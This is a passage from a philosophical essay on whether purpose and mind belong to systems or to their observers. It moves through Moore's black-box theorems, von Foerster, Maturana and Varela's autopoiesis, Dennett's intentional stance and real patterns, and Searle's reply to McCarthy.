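One of his results supports von Foerster. However long an experiment runs, some different machine would have given the same results. After a thousand button presses, for instance, a counter inside the machine could change its behaviour on press 1,001. Ranulph Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, concludes that an observer can never be certain about a non-trivial machine, because its behaviour may change. He is right if the observer knows nothing about how complicated the machine is.

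An observer who knows that the machine has at most, say, four states can rule out a counter that goes up to a thousand, because that would need far more states. Moore showed that if two states of a machine with n states differ in their behaviour at all, some sequence of no more than n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. If the machine can also get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify its whole table, apart from the numbering of the states and any duplicates among them. So, given a limit on the number of states, an observer can in principle work out a box like Ashby's from outside and know when the job is finished.

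Finite experiments can still be very long. A combination lock doesn't open until someone enters the right sequence. With four states and four inputs, that sequence has at most three steps, so there are only 64 to try. With 20 states, it could have 19 steps, and there would be about 275 billion to try. The other condition matters too, because a machine may leave a state and never return to it. Ashby called such states inaccessible and said that much the same happens in experiments on an organism that learns. For example, a rat that has been through a maze can't be retested as it was before its first trip.

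Moore also found that even an observer with a machine's complete table may be unable to discover which state it started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states that there is a machine for which no experiment can determine the starting state, although any two of its states can be told apart. His example has two buttons, 0 and 1, and an output that one can think of as a lamp.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
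|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine is in state 1, so the lamp is off, and the observer wants to find out which state it is in. If she presses 0, the lamp comes on, but it would also have come on from state 3. The machine is now in state 4 in either case, so she can no longer find out which state it started in. If she presses 1 instead, the lamp stays off, as it would have done from state 2, and the machine is now in state 3 in either case. Whichever button she presses, she loses the chance to find out what she would have learned by pressing the other.

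With two copies of the machine in the same state, she could press a different button on each and work out the answer. With only one machine, she can't find out which state it started in, but after one press she always knows which state it is in now. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares the theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits what anyone can know about an electron's position and velocity together. Physicists disagree about whether the electron has an exact position and velocity all along. Moore's machine definitely had a state all along, because anyone who had taken the back off beforehand could have read it.

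### Tests of pupils and rats

Von Foerster also applied his distinction to schools in the essay "Perception of the Future and the Future of Perception". He describes a pupil who starts school as a non-trivial machine, so nobody knows what answer he will give. When the teacher asks when Napoleon was born, "1769" is marked right and "Seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is marked wrong, although both give the same year. He concludes that "tests are devices to establish a measure of trivialization", and that a perfect score shows that the pupil is completely predictable and will cause society no surprises or trouble.

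This can't be quite right, because a pupil who answers "green" to every question is completely predictable and gets no marks. A test measures agreement with the answer key. Something can also be trivial in von Foerster's sense without being stupid or having learned by rote. A machine that adds any two numbers correctly is trivial, even though it can do sums that nobody has ever set. The Napoleon example makes a better point: an examiner with a fixed key will miss good answers that the key's author didn't think of. When that happens, an observer can learn more from the mark about the examiner than about the pupil.

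Von Foerster made a similar argument about animals. He modelled a rat in a Y-shaped maze, with a shock on the left and food on the right, as a machine with eight states. The rat turns left in states 1 to 4 and right in states 5 to 8. A shock moves it to the next state, and food leaves its state unchanged. An experimenter who doesn't know the starting state will give the rat a 4 in 8 chance of turning right on the first trial, 5 in 8 on the second, and so on up to certainty on the fifth.

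Psychologists call this sort of improvement "learning". Von Foerster pointed out that their equations for it also describe someone repeatedly drawing balls from an urn, throwing away the black ones and putting back the white ones. White becomes more likely as the draws continue, but hardly anyone would say that the urn has learned to produce white balls. Von Foerster thought the experimenter was the clearest example of a learner in these experiments.

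The comparison shows how little an observer can learn from a rising curve. But the rat and the urn look alike only because the experimenter stopped testing so early. If she now swapped the food and the shock, she would see that only the model rat can adjust to a change. The rat turns right, gets a shock and moves through its remaining states until it returns to state 1, where it turns left and gets the food. The urn has no black balls left, so it keeps producing white ones for ever.

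### Including the observer

Ashby had noticed that an experimenter who acts on a box and responds to what it does forms a single system with it. Von Foerster made this the basis of what he called second-order cybernetics. First-order cybernetics studies observed systems, such as a thermostat or a rat, while second-order cybernetics studies "observing systems", which include the person doing the study. In his lecture *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) justified including the observer by pointing out that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory would have to explain how somebody came to write it.

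That seems right, and it is a good reason to study experimenters as well as their rats. Von Foerster also called it nonsense to require that a description leave out the observer's properties, because an observer with no properties couldn't describe anything. But a description can depend on those properties without including them. A surveyor needs eyes to make a map, but the map doesn't have to mention them, and another surveyor with worse eyesight and a better telescope can check it.

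Von Foerster's examples are more persuasive than this argument. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, he says, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. Likewise, "spinach is good" describes a relation between the spinach's chemistry and the person eating it, whereas "spinach is green" describes the spinach. He thought order was a relation too. The sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2 looks disordered until someone points out that the digits' English names are in alphabetical order.

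This kind of order does depend on a frame, since the alphabetical order of the same digits in German would be 8, 3, 1, 5, 9, 6, 7, 4, 2. Once the language is fixed, however, there is a right answer, and a reader who sees only a mess has overlooked something. Von Foerster concluded instead that we invent order and disorder. After one talk, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram asked him why, then, things happened in the laboratory that surprised him. Von Foerster replied that Pribram was so inventive that he even invented his surprises. The reply is funny but doesn't answer the question well. Ashby really had invented his box, and he still spent hours at the kitchen table with it.

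Purpose is a harder case. Cyberneticians had defined it in terms of feedback since 1943, but that definition doesn't settle whose purpose it is. Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who built early teaching machines, distinguished a purpose "for" a system from a purpose "of" it. In von Foerster's account of this distinction, the observer enters the system either by stipulating the system's purpose or by stipulating his own.

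When a householder sets the thermostat to 20 °C, a warm room is her purpose for the thermostat. If we count her and the thermostat as one system, it becomes a purpose of that system, because she is now part of it. The only change is that the dial setting is now a variable within the system instead of an input to it. The furnace burns the same amount of gas either way. But an observer who thought the thermostat chose its own temperature would still be mistaken, and could discover this by watching the dial for a year and seeing that it moved only when somebody turned it.

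### Which reading the black box supports

The black box mainly supports the evidential reading. A box has its states and rules whether or not anyone has worked them out, and observers can identify them better if they can run more tests, know the maximum number of states or can open the box. By Moore's theorem, an observer may be unable to recover the starting state, but that state still doesn't depend on her. The relational reading fits the choice of variables, and also purposes, to the extent that they depend on where an observer draws the system's boundary. The black box doesn't support the projection reading, because an observer can attribute the wrong table to a box only if another table is right.

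A table of a machine's states and outputs isn't enough to determine whether the machine is intelligent. Ashby's box kept a group of graduate students up all night, though it could only turn two lights on and off. Someone who knew its complete table would still need a standard for deciding which tables belong to intelligent machines, and studying boxes might not provide one.

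## Behaviour and purpose as the observer's description in autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that a table of inputs and outputs leaves out what makes a living thing alive. Such a table suits a car or a radio, which somebody built to turn one thing into another, whereas a cell mainly produces itself. They also concluded that cells and animals have no purposes and that any purpose we find in them belongs to our description, though Varela later changed his mind about this.

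### How a cell makes itself

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) call a system autopoietic if it is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct object in space. In a cell, DNA helps to specify proteins, including enzymes that drive the reactions that make more DNA, more proteins and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane holds everything close enough together for the reactions to continue, and it decays if the reactions stop.

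Maturana and Varela held that a physical system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic. A car isn't autopoietic, because a factory made its parts and driving it doesn't produce new ones. Reproduction isn't part of the definition, so a sterile mule still counts as alive.

They relied on two further ideas. *Structural determination* means that a system's structure, its actual parts and the relations between them, fixes how it will change, while outside events only trigger the change. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, describes bacteria that tumble until they happen to face towards more sugar, then swim forward. They can do this because receptors in their membranes detect sugar. A bacterium without these receptors could meet the same sugar and keep tumbling.

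This principle applies to everything. For example, a hammer breaks a window but bounces off a tyre. The outside event still matters, though. The table of a non-trivial machine fixes what each button would do, but the person pressing the buttons still affects what happens. Likewise, removing the sugar without altering the bacterium will change how it swims.

*Operational closure* means that the processes in a system depend on one another in a loop. In a cell, enzymes drive reactions that in turn produce the enzymes and the membrane. Such a system still has to take in food and get rid of waste to survive, but Maturana and Varela said that autopoietic systems have no inputs or outputs. They accepted that an experimenter could treat sugar as an input and swimming as an output, but thought that this would not reveal how the cell is organised. That seems right, because a record of sugar levels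 and swimming directions would leave out the fact that the bacterium is building its own membrane. The record could still be true of the bacterium, though.

### Maturana's argument of 1970

Maturana had already made the case against purpose in "Biology of Cognition", an essay that grew out of a talk he gave in 1969 at von Foerster's invitation. Its first premise is "Anything said is said by an observer." He meant a human observer, who is a living system and so shares whatever is true of living systems. An observer can see an organism and its surroundings at the same time and deal with each separately. Someone watching a frog catch a fly, for instance, sees both the frog and the fly.

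The second premise is that a nervous system only relates its own states to one another. Light changes cells in the frog's eye, but after that each nerve cell receives only the activity of other cells. That activity eventually moves the frog's muscles, which changes what its eyes and skin detect, which leads to more nerve activity. If a fly and a moving speck of dirt produce the same pattern of activity, the frog's nervous system can't tell them apart, even though an observer can.

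Maturana came to this view through experiments on colour vision. In 1959, he and three colleagues published a well-known paper on frogs, based on the assumption that the eye detects features of an independent world. When he began studying colour in pigeons in 1964, he couldn't match the activity of retinal cells to the colours of objects, partly because many different combinations of light produce the same colour experience. He had more success when he compared the activity with the experience of colour. He concluded that nothing within the nervous system's own operation distinguishes perception from hallucination.

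Maturana also cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein on cats raised in darkness. A cat that was always carried by another cat when in the light didn't learn to guide itself by sight. Maturana took this to show that guiding oneself by sight means matching muscle activity to sensory activity, not handling an environment.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the second premise. If many kinds of light produce the same experience of colour, the visual system discards some information about light, but it may keep the rest. The cats needed to move for themselves, but they also needed light and something to look at. Each nerve cell may respond only to its neighbours, just as each person in a bucket line deals only with the next person, but the signals the cells pass along still come from outside the nervous system.

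Maturana then argued that purpose, representation and successful behaviour all involve comparing an organism with its surroundings. Saying that the frog aimed at the fly, or that its brain represented the fly, requires considering both animals. The observer can do that, but the nervous system can't, because it has only its own states. These notions therefore belong to the observer's description. "A living system is not a goal-directed system", he wrote, and two years later he and Varela called living systems "purposeless".

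The first premise, that everything said is said by an observer, does little to show that purpose belongs only to the observer's description. It applies equally to the statement that cells are autopoietic, which Maturana and Varela didn't regard as only a way of talking. They treated purpose differently on the grounds that purposes and functions don't take part in producing anything. In one of Maturana's examples, a component A acts on B, B acts on C, and as a result the cell makes less of D. An observer who sees the whole chain may say that A controls the production of D. Maturana thought that only the steps between neighbours happen in the cell, and that "control" is the observer's summary.

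But if someone removes A and the cell then makes more of D, that is a fact about the cell, and it would be true even if A disappeared by accident and nobody was watching. The observer has to look at the whole chain to discover the relation between A and D, but looking doesn't create it. Bennett would say the same of an animal's beliefs and wants.

Maturana used a thought experiment to argue against the notion of a genetic plan. He imagined hiring two teams of thirteen workers to build two houses. The first team has a leader with drawings of the finished house. The workers in the second team each have a copy of a book that doesn't mention houses, pipes or windows, and only gives instructions for what to do in each position relative to the other workers. Both teams build a house, though the second team need not know that it has. Maturana thought that genes work like the second team's book,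 so it is a mistake to look in them for a description of the organism.

This is a good argument against the idea that DNA contains a picture of the organism. It is a weaker argument against purpose, because somebody in the story wanted a house and presumably wrote the book accordingly. Nobody wrote the genes, but natural selection preserved them because of what they lead to, and one would still have to show that this gives them no purpose in any sense. Varela, at least, later accepted some talk of codes. According to the *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, he agreed in 1979 that a triplet of DNA bases "encodes" an amino acid, so long as this is shorthand for a regular chain of events within the cell.

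### The navigator in the submarine

Maturana illustrated the argument with a pilot who flies and lands in total darkness by watching his instruments. When he climbs out, his friends congratulate him on a perfect landing. He is bewildered, because all he did was keep certain readings within certain limits.

In *The tree of knowledge*, Maturana and Varela (1987) compare a nervous system to a navigator who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. People on the shore watch it surface and praise him over the radio for avoiding the reefs. A real pilot would know that he had landed a plane, but the navigator doesn't understand the praise, because he has only ever dealt with dials and levers. On Maturana and Varela's view, a nervous system also works without reference to anything like reefs, which appear only in an observer's description of what it does.

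The navigator didn't intend to avoid any reefs, since he had never heard of them, but the submarine may still have been steered clear of them. Suppose a current pushes it towards a reef, a dial moves, and the navigator pulls a lever that turns it away. If this happens reliably, wherever the current comes from, then the submarine has a goal in the thin sense used in cybernetics, because it returns to a safe course when disturbed. If the dials are unconnected to anything outside and the submarine has just been lucky, it has no such goal. Towing it towards more reefs would show which is true, and the result wouldn't depend on what the navigator knew or whether anyone was watching from the shore.

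So the navigator's ignorance shows only that part of a system may not know what the whole system does. He is right that he kept the needles within their limits, and the people on the shore are right that the submarine avoided the reefs, which it did because he kept the needles there.

The story doesn't get rid of goals altogether. Maturana called it the pilot's "task" to keep the readings within limits, which is a goal, though it concerns the instruments rather than landing the plane. He and Varela also said that an autopoietic system holds its own organisation constant while its parts change and its surroundings disturb it. A cybernetician would call that a goal. Part of the disagreement is therefore over whether a goal requires more than holding something constant, and the submarine story can't settle that.

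The description in terms of dials also doesn't explain why the navigator survives. Keeping a needle between two marks helps a submarine only if the needle's position is related to where the reefs are. Explaining why this navigator is still alive after forty years, when another who kept the needles elsewhere has drowned, therefore requires mentioning the reefs. Maturana conceded that talk of acting on an environment may seem adequate for studying adaptation, but thought it misleading about how a living system is organised.

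The story is also an odd illustration of observer-dependence. Levin worries that outsiders underrate a system because they can't see what it is doing, but here only the outsiders can see what the submarine is doing. This fits the evidential reading quite well, with the navigator inside as the badly placed observer.

### Who observes the observer

The people on the shore have nervous systems too. If a nervous system only relates its own states to one another, they are in the same position as the navigator, and they know the reef only as a pattern in their own neural states. They would then have no access to the organism and its surroundings that the navigator lacks. If they can instead learn about reefs through their eyes, the navigator could presumably do the same through his instruments, given better ones and more time.

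This view also risks a regress. If it takes an observer to describe something as having a purpose, it may take a second observer to describe the first as observing, and so on.

Maturana accepted that observers are as closed as other living things. He said we can't describe a world independent of us, because any description would be something else we do. He thought we need to assume that something underlies our interactions, but can't say what it is like. He denied that this was solipsism, the view that only the self exists. Still, *Feeling the signs* describes Varela's late work as an attempt to overcome the "solipsistic dangers" of this early period.

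Maturana tried to stop the regress by explaining how a living system becomes an observer, so that, in his phrase, "the observer explains the observer". Animals can direct one another's behaviour, as when one monkey's call makes another look up. In some animals, the nervous system can also treat its own states as if they were separate objects. An animal that can do both can respond to its own signals, then to its responses to them, and eventually describe itself describing things, which makes it an observer. This requires at least two animals with similar abilities, but no one else has to certify the result.

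This explanation is circular, since an observer has to give it. Maturana (1978) acknowledged this in *Biology of Language*, writing that because he wanted a scientific account of the observer, he had to start from the fact that science depends on the subject who does it.

The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld was sympathetic to Maturana's account of the observer, but needed more than ten years to find an interpretation of it that satisfied him. *Distinguishing the Observer* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) proposes that observers come about by making distinctions, including the one between themselves and everything else. In von Glasersfeld's view, Descartes should have said, "by distinguishing, I create myself as observer". Gerhard Roth had objected that Maturana has two contradictory starting points, the observer who constructs the world and the living organism that is supposed to produce the observer.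 Von Glasersfeld replied that a circle has no starting point, and compared Maturana's reader to someone walking in thick fog on a glacier who eventually comes upon their own footprints.

Some of this circularity is harmless. Biologists can study how biologists evolved, for example. The circularity causes trouble when combined with the claim that purposes exist only in descriptions. If we can say nothing about a world beyond our descriptions, then cells, membranes and nerve cells are in the same position as purposes, and calling purpose part of the observer's description doesn't distinguish it from them. But if we can say that cells really make their own membranes, we need some other reason to deny that they really have goals.

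Von Glasersfeld's answer to the regress makes this worse for Maturana. It works only if an organism can make distinctions whether or not anyone describes it as doing so, which means that at least one activity, apparently a rather mental one, belongs to the organism itself. Von Glasersfeld admitted that Maturana says nothing about where the necessary consciousness comes from and, as far as he knew, nothing about the ability to reflect. He also thought that coherence isn't enough to recommend a philosophy. Leibniz's theory that the world consists of mind-like units was perfectly coherent but never became widely accepted.

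### Varela's change of mind

Varela continued to reject purpose into the early 1990s. In June 1999, the philosopher Evan Thompson, who had written a book with him, asked by email whether he still did. Thompson reports that Varela was "still quite suspicious" of it and preferred to speak of "sense-making", by which he meant how an organism gives significance to its surroundings. Thompson replied, in effect, that this sounded like purpose under another name. By December, Varela had accepted a purposiveness "intrinsic to life in action". His paper with Andreas Weber defending the new view came out in 2002, the year after he died.

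Weber and Varela's *Life after Kant* (2002) begins with Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. Kant called an organism a natural purpose because it is "both cause and effect of itself". Each part of a tree exists through the other parts and for their sake, whereas an artefact such as a watch serves a purpose outside itself. This account closely resembles autopoiesis. But Kant claimed only that human minds have to judge organisms in this way, and he thought we couldn't know whether organisms really have purposes.

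The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that an organism has to keep exchanging its matter to remain the same organism, and dies if it stops. Its existence therefore depends on its own activity and is always at risk, and Jonas thought that this gives even the simplest organism a concern for its own survival. He added that we understand purpose in other creatures because we are living bodies ourselves and want to go on living.

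Weber and Varela thought that autopoiesis gave Jonas the scientific theory he lacked. A system that produces itself is an individual, and it lasts only as long as it keeps producing itself. Some of what happens around it helps it and some harms it, so its surroundings acquire a value for it. Sucrose, for example, has a chemical structure and spreads through water whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only because a bacterium can use it to keep going. On this view, the bacterium's basic purpose is to maintain itself, and from this follows a further purpose, to make sense of its surroundings in terms of what helps or harms it.

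They kept the definition of autopoiesis, the idea that sucrose has no significance in itself, and the connection between purpose and a point of view. They dropped the claim that the point of view has to be an outside observer's, because in their account the organism supplies its own. They also stopped trying to keep value and subjectivity out of biology, and wrote that organisms are "subjects having purposes".

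Varela never explained how this fitted with his earlier writing, so Thompson tried to. On his account, Maturana and Varela had been right to say that purpose isn't part of the organisation, because the definition of autopoiesis still doesn't include it. Purpose appears when an actual organism deals with an actual environment. It would then be a relation, as in the relational reading, but one between the bacterium and the sugar that doesn't depend on a biologist observing them.

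A bacterium in a sealed flask will starve without sugar even if nobody ever opens the flask, so what counts as food for it doesn't depend on us. It is harder to show that the bacterium has a purpose. Sugar helps it survive, but it doesn't follow that it is trying to survive, and Varela in 1972 could have accepted the first claim and denied the second. Later definitions of agency based on self-maintenance face the same problem.

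Jonas supported talk of purpose by appealing to our own experience of wanting to live. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), object that this is anthropomorphism and hard to reconcile with science. They prefer an account closer to Maturana's. One reply, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same accusation. Another, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, says that Villalobos and Ward overlook the attempt to justify talk of purpose scientifically.

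Villalobos and Ward seem to be right about the appeal to experience, at least if it is meant as evidence, since people who feel their own desires strongly have also attributed desires to lightning. Thompson is more careful than Jonas. He doubts that a single cell is conscious and thinks that self-awareness probably requires a nervous system, so for him a bacterium can make sense of sugar without feeling anything about it.

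Weber and Varela repeat Jonas's claim that "life can only be known by life". If so, a mind without a body could know the position of every molecule in a pond without noticing that anything in it was alive. That would be a limit on the observer, and any bacteria in the pond would still be alive. But it is doubtful that this limit exists. Weber and Varela remark that most biochemists look at the loop between metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, and biochemists still seem able to tell a bacterium from a grain of sand.

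## The intentional stance and real patterns

Anyone who wonders whether a bacterium has goals has to start by observing it from outside. Daniel Dennett thought an observer could answer such questions by experiment. The observer treats the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, predicts what it will do, and counts how often the predictions come true. If they come true often enough, Dennett held, the thing does have beliefs and desires, and there is nothing further to find out.

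### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, or stances, that someone could use to predict a chess computer's next move.

A predictor who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of nature and the machine's physical state. She traces the effects of her typed move through every component until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a "pointless and herculean labor". In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer when something is wrong with it, for example when they predict that it won't play because it isn't plugged in.

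On the *design stance*, she assumes the machine will work as its designers intended. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions herself, as B does with Turing's paper machine, without knowing what the components are made of. Her prediction will fail if a component burns out.

When she takes the *intentional stance*, she also assumes that the machine is a rational player. She credits it with the goal of checkmate and with beliefs about where the pieces are, then works out what it ought to do. If her bishop attacks its rook and it can move the rook to safety without losing anything else, she expects it to do so. ("Intentional" comes from "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way beliefs and desires are about things, and doesn't mean "deliberate" here.) Her prediction can fail even when nothing is broken, because the program may play badly or the best move may be too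 hard for her to find.

The intentional stance often narrows a chess computer's options to perhaps half a dozen moves without picking one. Dennett still thought it was the only practical stance for someone playing against the best programs of 1971, which had become too complex for their own designers to follow step by step. He added that a player could always refuse to adopt the stance toward the computer and "accept its checkmates".

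In *True Believers*, Dennett turned the strategy into a criterion by arguing that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. People and most other mammals easily meet this criterion. The stance even works a little for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that he had protected his water pump by assuming that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

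To meet this criterion, a system must be one for which the intentional stance gives us predictions that we didn't already have. Without this requirement, even a lectern would qualify. Dennett imagined someone saying that a lectern believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett replied that we already knew it wouldn't and chose its beliefs to suit.

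### Prediction from goals and prediction from mechanism

Turing wrote in 1948 that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Dennett seems to say almost the opposite, since he treats successful prediction as the reason for attributing a mind.

Turing and Dennett had different kinds of prediction in mind. B, who works the paper machine, can predict all its moves from its mechanism by doing the arithmetic, and could do so without knowing that he was playing chess. C, in the other room, can't do the arithmetic but predicts from a goal, expecting the opponent to protect its rook. Turing noticed that B's kind of prediction makes people less inclined to see intelligence, while Dennett's criterion requires C's kind to work. Both kinds can work on the same machine, so Turing could be right about when people see intelligence and Dennett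 could also be right about what it takes to have a mind.

We can tell the two kinds apart by changing the program. If we replace it with one that plays equally well, B's arithmetic becomes useless, but C's expectations are about as good as before. If we rewrite it so that it tries to lose, C has to start again too. Predicting from a goal also doesn't require knowing the next move. A weak player can be sure that a strong program will beat her without being able to predict any of its moves.

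Dennett also wanted psychologists to explain intelligence by finding the mechanism behind it. He wrote that a psychologist who describes part of the brain as reading a signal takes out a "loan of intelligence", because reading requires intelligence. The psychologist repays the loan by explaining that part in terms of simpler parts, and eventually in terms of parts that have no intelligence at all.

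### The Martians

Dennett's answer to the lectern example creates a difficulty, because what we can already predict depends on who we are. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this with Dennett by imagining Martians to whom we would seem as simple as thermostats seem to us. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance by calculating the path of every particle, without supposing that any stockbroker wants anything. If having beliefs means being something the intentional stance helps to predict, we seem to have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

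Dennett thought it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He imagined Martians who could predict each movement of a broker's fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. Countless other movements, including another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argued that Martians who didn't see what all these movements have in common would have "failed to see a real pattern". In his view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter.

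Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a crash. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because the human did none of these calculations.

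The Martians could still be missing a pattern even if they can calculate what would have happened had the broker used his other hand, because it is possible to know all the facts from which a pattern follows without noticing it. Someone might know the square of every whole number up to a thousand and not notice that none of them ends in 7. On this view, the Martians are badly placed observers in the evidential sense, because they are so good at physics that they overlook minds.

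Humans can put themselves in the Martians' position with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two will stay as it is, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the next state of any grid with certainty.

Yet Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* that one could in principle build a computer out of these cells, and so a computer that plays chess. He cites an estimate of about 10^13 cells for a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who applied the rule to every cell would predict every cell correctly, but might never realise that she was watching a game of chess. An observer who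 did realise it could often guess the next move in her head.

### Measuring a pattern

Dennett based his account of what makes a pattern real on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. By this standard, data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full.

Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while describing the bars takes far fewer. Dennett then added random errors to the printing, at different rates for different pictures. The sender can still describe a picture as the bars plus a list of the wrong dots.

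Dennett doesn't work out how long the list would be, but information theory gives the answer. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong, the best possible code needs on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. With 1% of dots wrong, each wrong dot costs about 6.6 bits and each right one about 0.0145 bits. Nine wrong dots and 891 right ones therefore cost about 73 bits.

| Dots that are wrong | Expected number | Bits with the best code | Bits if each wrong dot is listed by its number |
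|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

At 25% noise, the best code still saves 170 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the bars. At 50%, it saves nothing, because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and knowing about the bars doesn't help anyone guess it. The program that printed this picture started from bars, but the dots contain no information about them.

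The last column shows what happens if the sender gives the position of each wrong dot, which takes about ten bits per dot. This saves nothing even at 10%, when people can still see the bars easily. So the reality of a pattern can't depend on which description an observer happens to think of. Dennett allowed for this by saying that a pattern exists if a shorter description does, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He pointed out that we would probably miss the bars if someone gave us the same data in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that already exist but that we miss.

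Dennett argued that naming one of the pictures "F" and sending only that letter would not work as a general system, because every possible picture would need a name. There are 2^900 possible pictures, so some names would have to be 900 bits long. The observer could reserve short names for a few favourites, but the receiver would then need a codebook containing those pictures.

The bars also don't show what kind of process made them. Dennett printed similar bars by scattering dots around five centre lines, then repeatedly recolouring small groups of neighbouring dots to match the majority in each group. This sharpened the edges, though no instruction specified where an edge should go. He used the example to argue against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching, sentence-like structures. Dennett thought that people's behaviour could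 fit a neat description in terms of beliefs even if the processes in their brains were less orderly.

### Two observers with different patterns

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones bets on the bars and is wrong 33% of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones takes to be random errors, so he is wrong only 5% of the time. If each stakes £1 per dot at even odds, then over 900 dots Jones makes about £300 and Brown about £810. But if Brown needs three times as long to work out each bet, Jones will make more money in an afternoon. Jones can say that his pattern must be real, because otherwise he would be broke. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, where people have got rich by selling the patterns but nobody has by betting on them.

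Jones and Brown are each right that there is a pattern and right about how often it fails, but the compression test can still rank their real patterns. With the best code, Jones's errors take about 823 bits to list and Brown's take about 258. Brown's complete description of the data is therefore shorter, unless his regularity takes at least 565 bits more to state than Jones's bars do. Whether Brown's extra accuracy is worth the extra work depends on what each man wants.

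In Dennett's harder case, Jones and Brown have rival accounts of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Both accounts predict her well, but they sometimes disagree about what she'll do, and neither man can find anything in his errors that would help him improve. Suppose they predict a long series of two-way choices, such as whether she'll order the steak or the lobster. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68% of the choices and be right about 94% of those. On the remaining 32%, each will be right half the time.

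Dennett concluded that two accounts of Ella's beliefs could be "equally real" patterns, with no deeper fact about which gave her real beliefs, and that the choice between them would be "up to the observer". He accepted this even if Brown correctly predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about the lobster.

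This is hard to accept, partly because only one of the two predictions about Ella came true. But both men can be right about how well their accounts do overall. A third person who consulted both would have an advantage over either, because she could bet heavily when they agreed and not bet when they disagreed. Each account apparently captures something about Ella that the other leaves out. That is a reason to keep looking for a single best account before calling the choice a matter of taste, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

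### Searle's objection and the thermostat

John Searle thought this approach confused two kinds of feature. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he calls a feature intrinsic if it exists independently of any observer, and observer-relative otherwise. A banknote's mass is intrinsic, but its value is observer-relative, since the note would be worthless if nobody accepted money.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that human beliefs are intrinsic, whereas we attribute beliefs to a thermostat only by metaphor. He says we find it natural to talk as if our tools had purposes because they extend our own. He also argues that if the difference between minds and other things depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. Searle therefore takes something like the projection reading of thermostats and the evidential reading of people.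 A related argument holds that a computer's thoughts would derive their meaning only from its programmer's thoughts. Nanay (2006) describes this as one of the most influential arguments against thinking computers.

Searle was responding to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He asked readers to think hard about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He asserted that it has none, and admitted that he gave no argument for this. He regarded it as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins, and concluded that any theory that denies it is false.

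In the 1979 paper, McCarthy called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He gave the thermostat three beliefs about the room and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no opinion about whether the heating was on or who won the battle of Waterloo. His rules require the beliefs to be reasonably consistent and to lead to actions that serve the goal. They also favour the fewest beliefs that account for the behaviour, so a stone gets none. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complicated than thermostats. Searle complained that on this view the mind is everywhere. McCarthy fairly replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never said that all machinery believes things.

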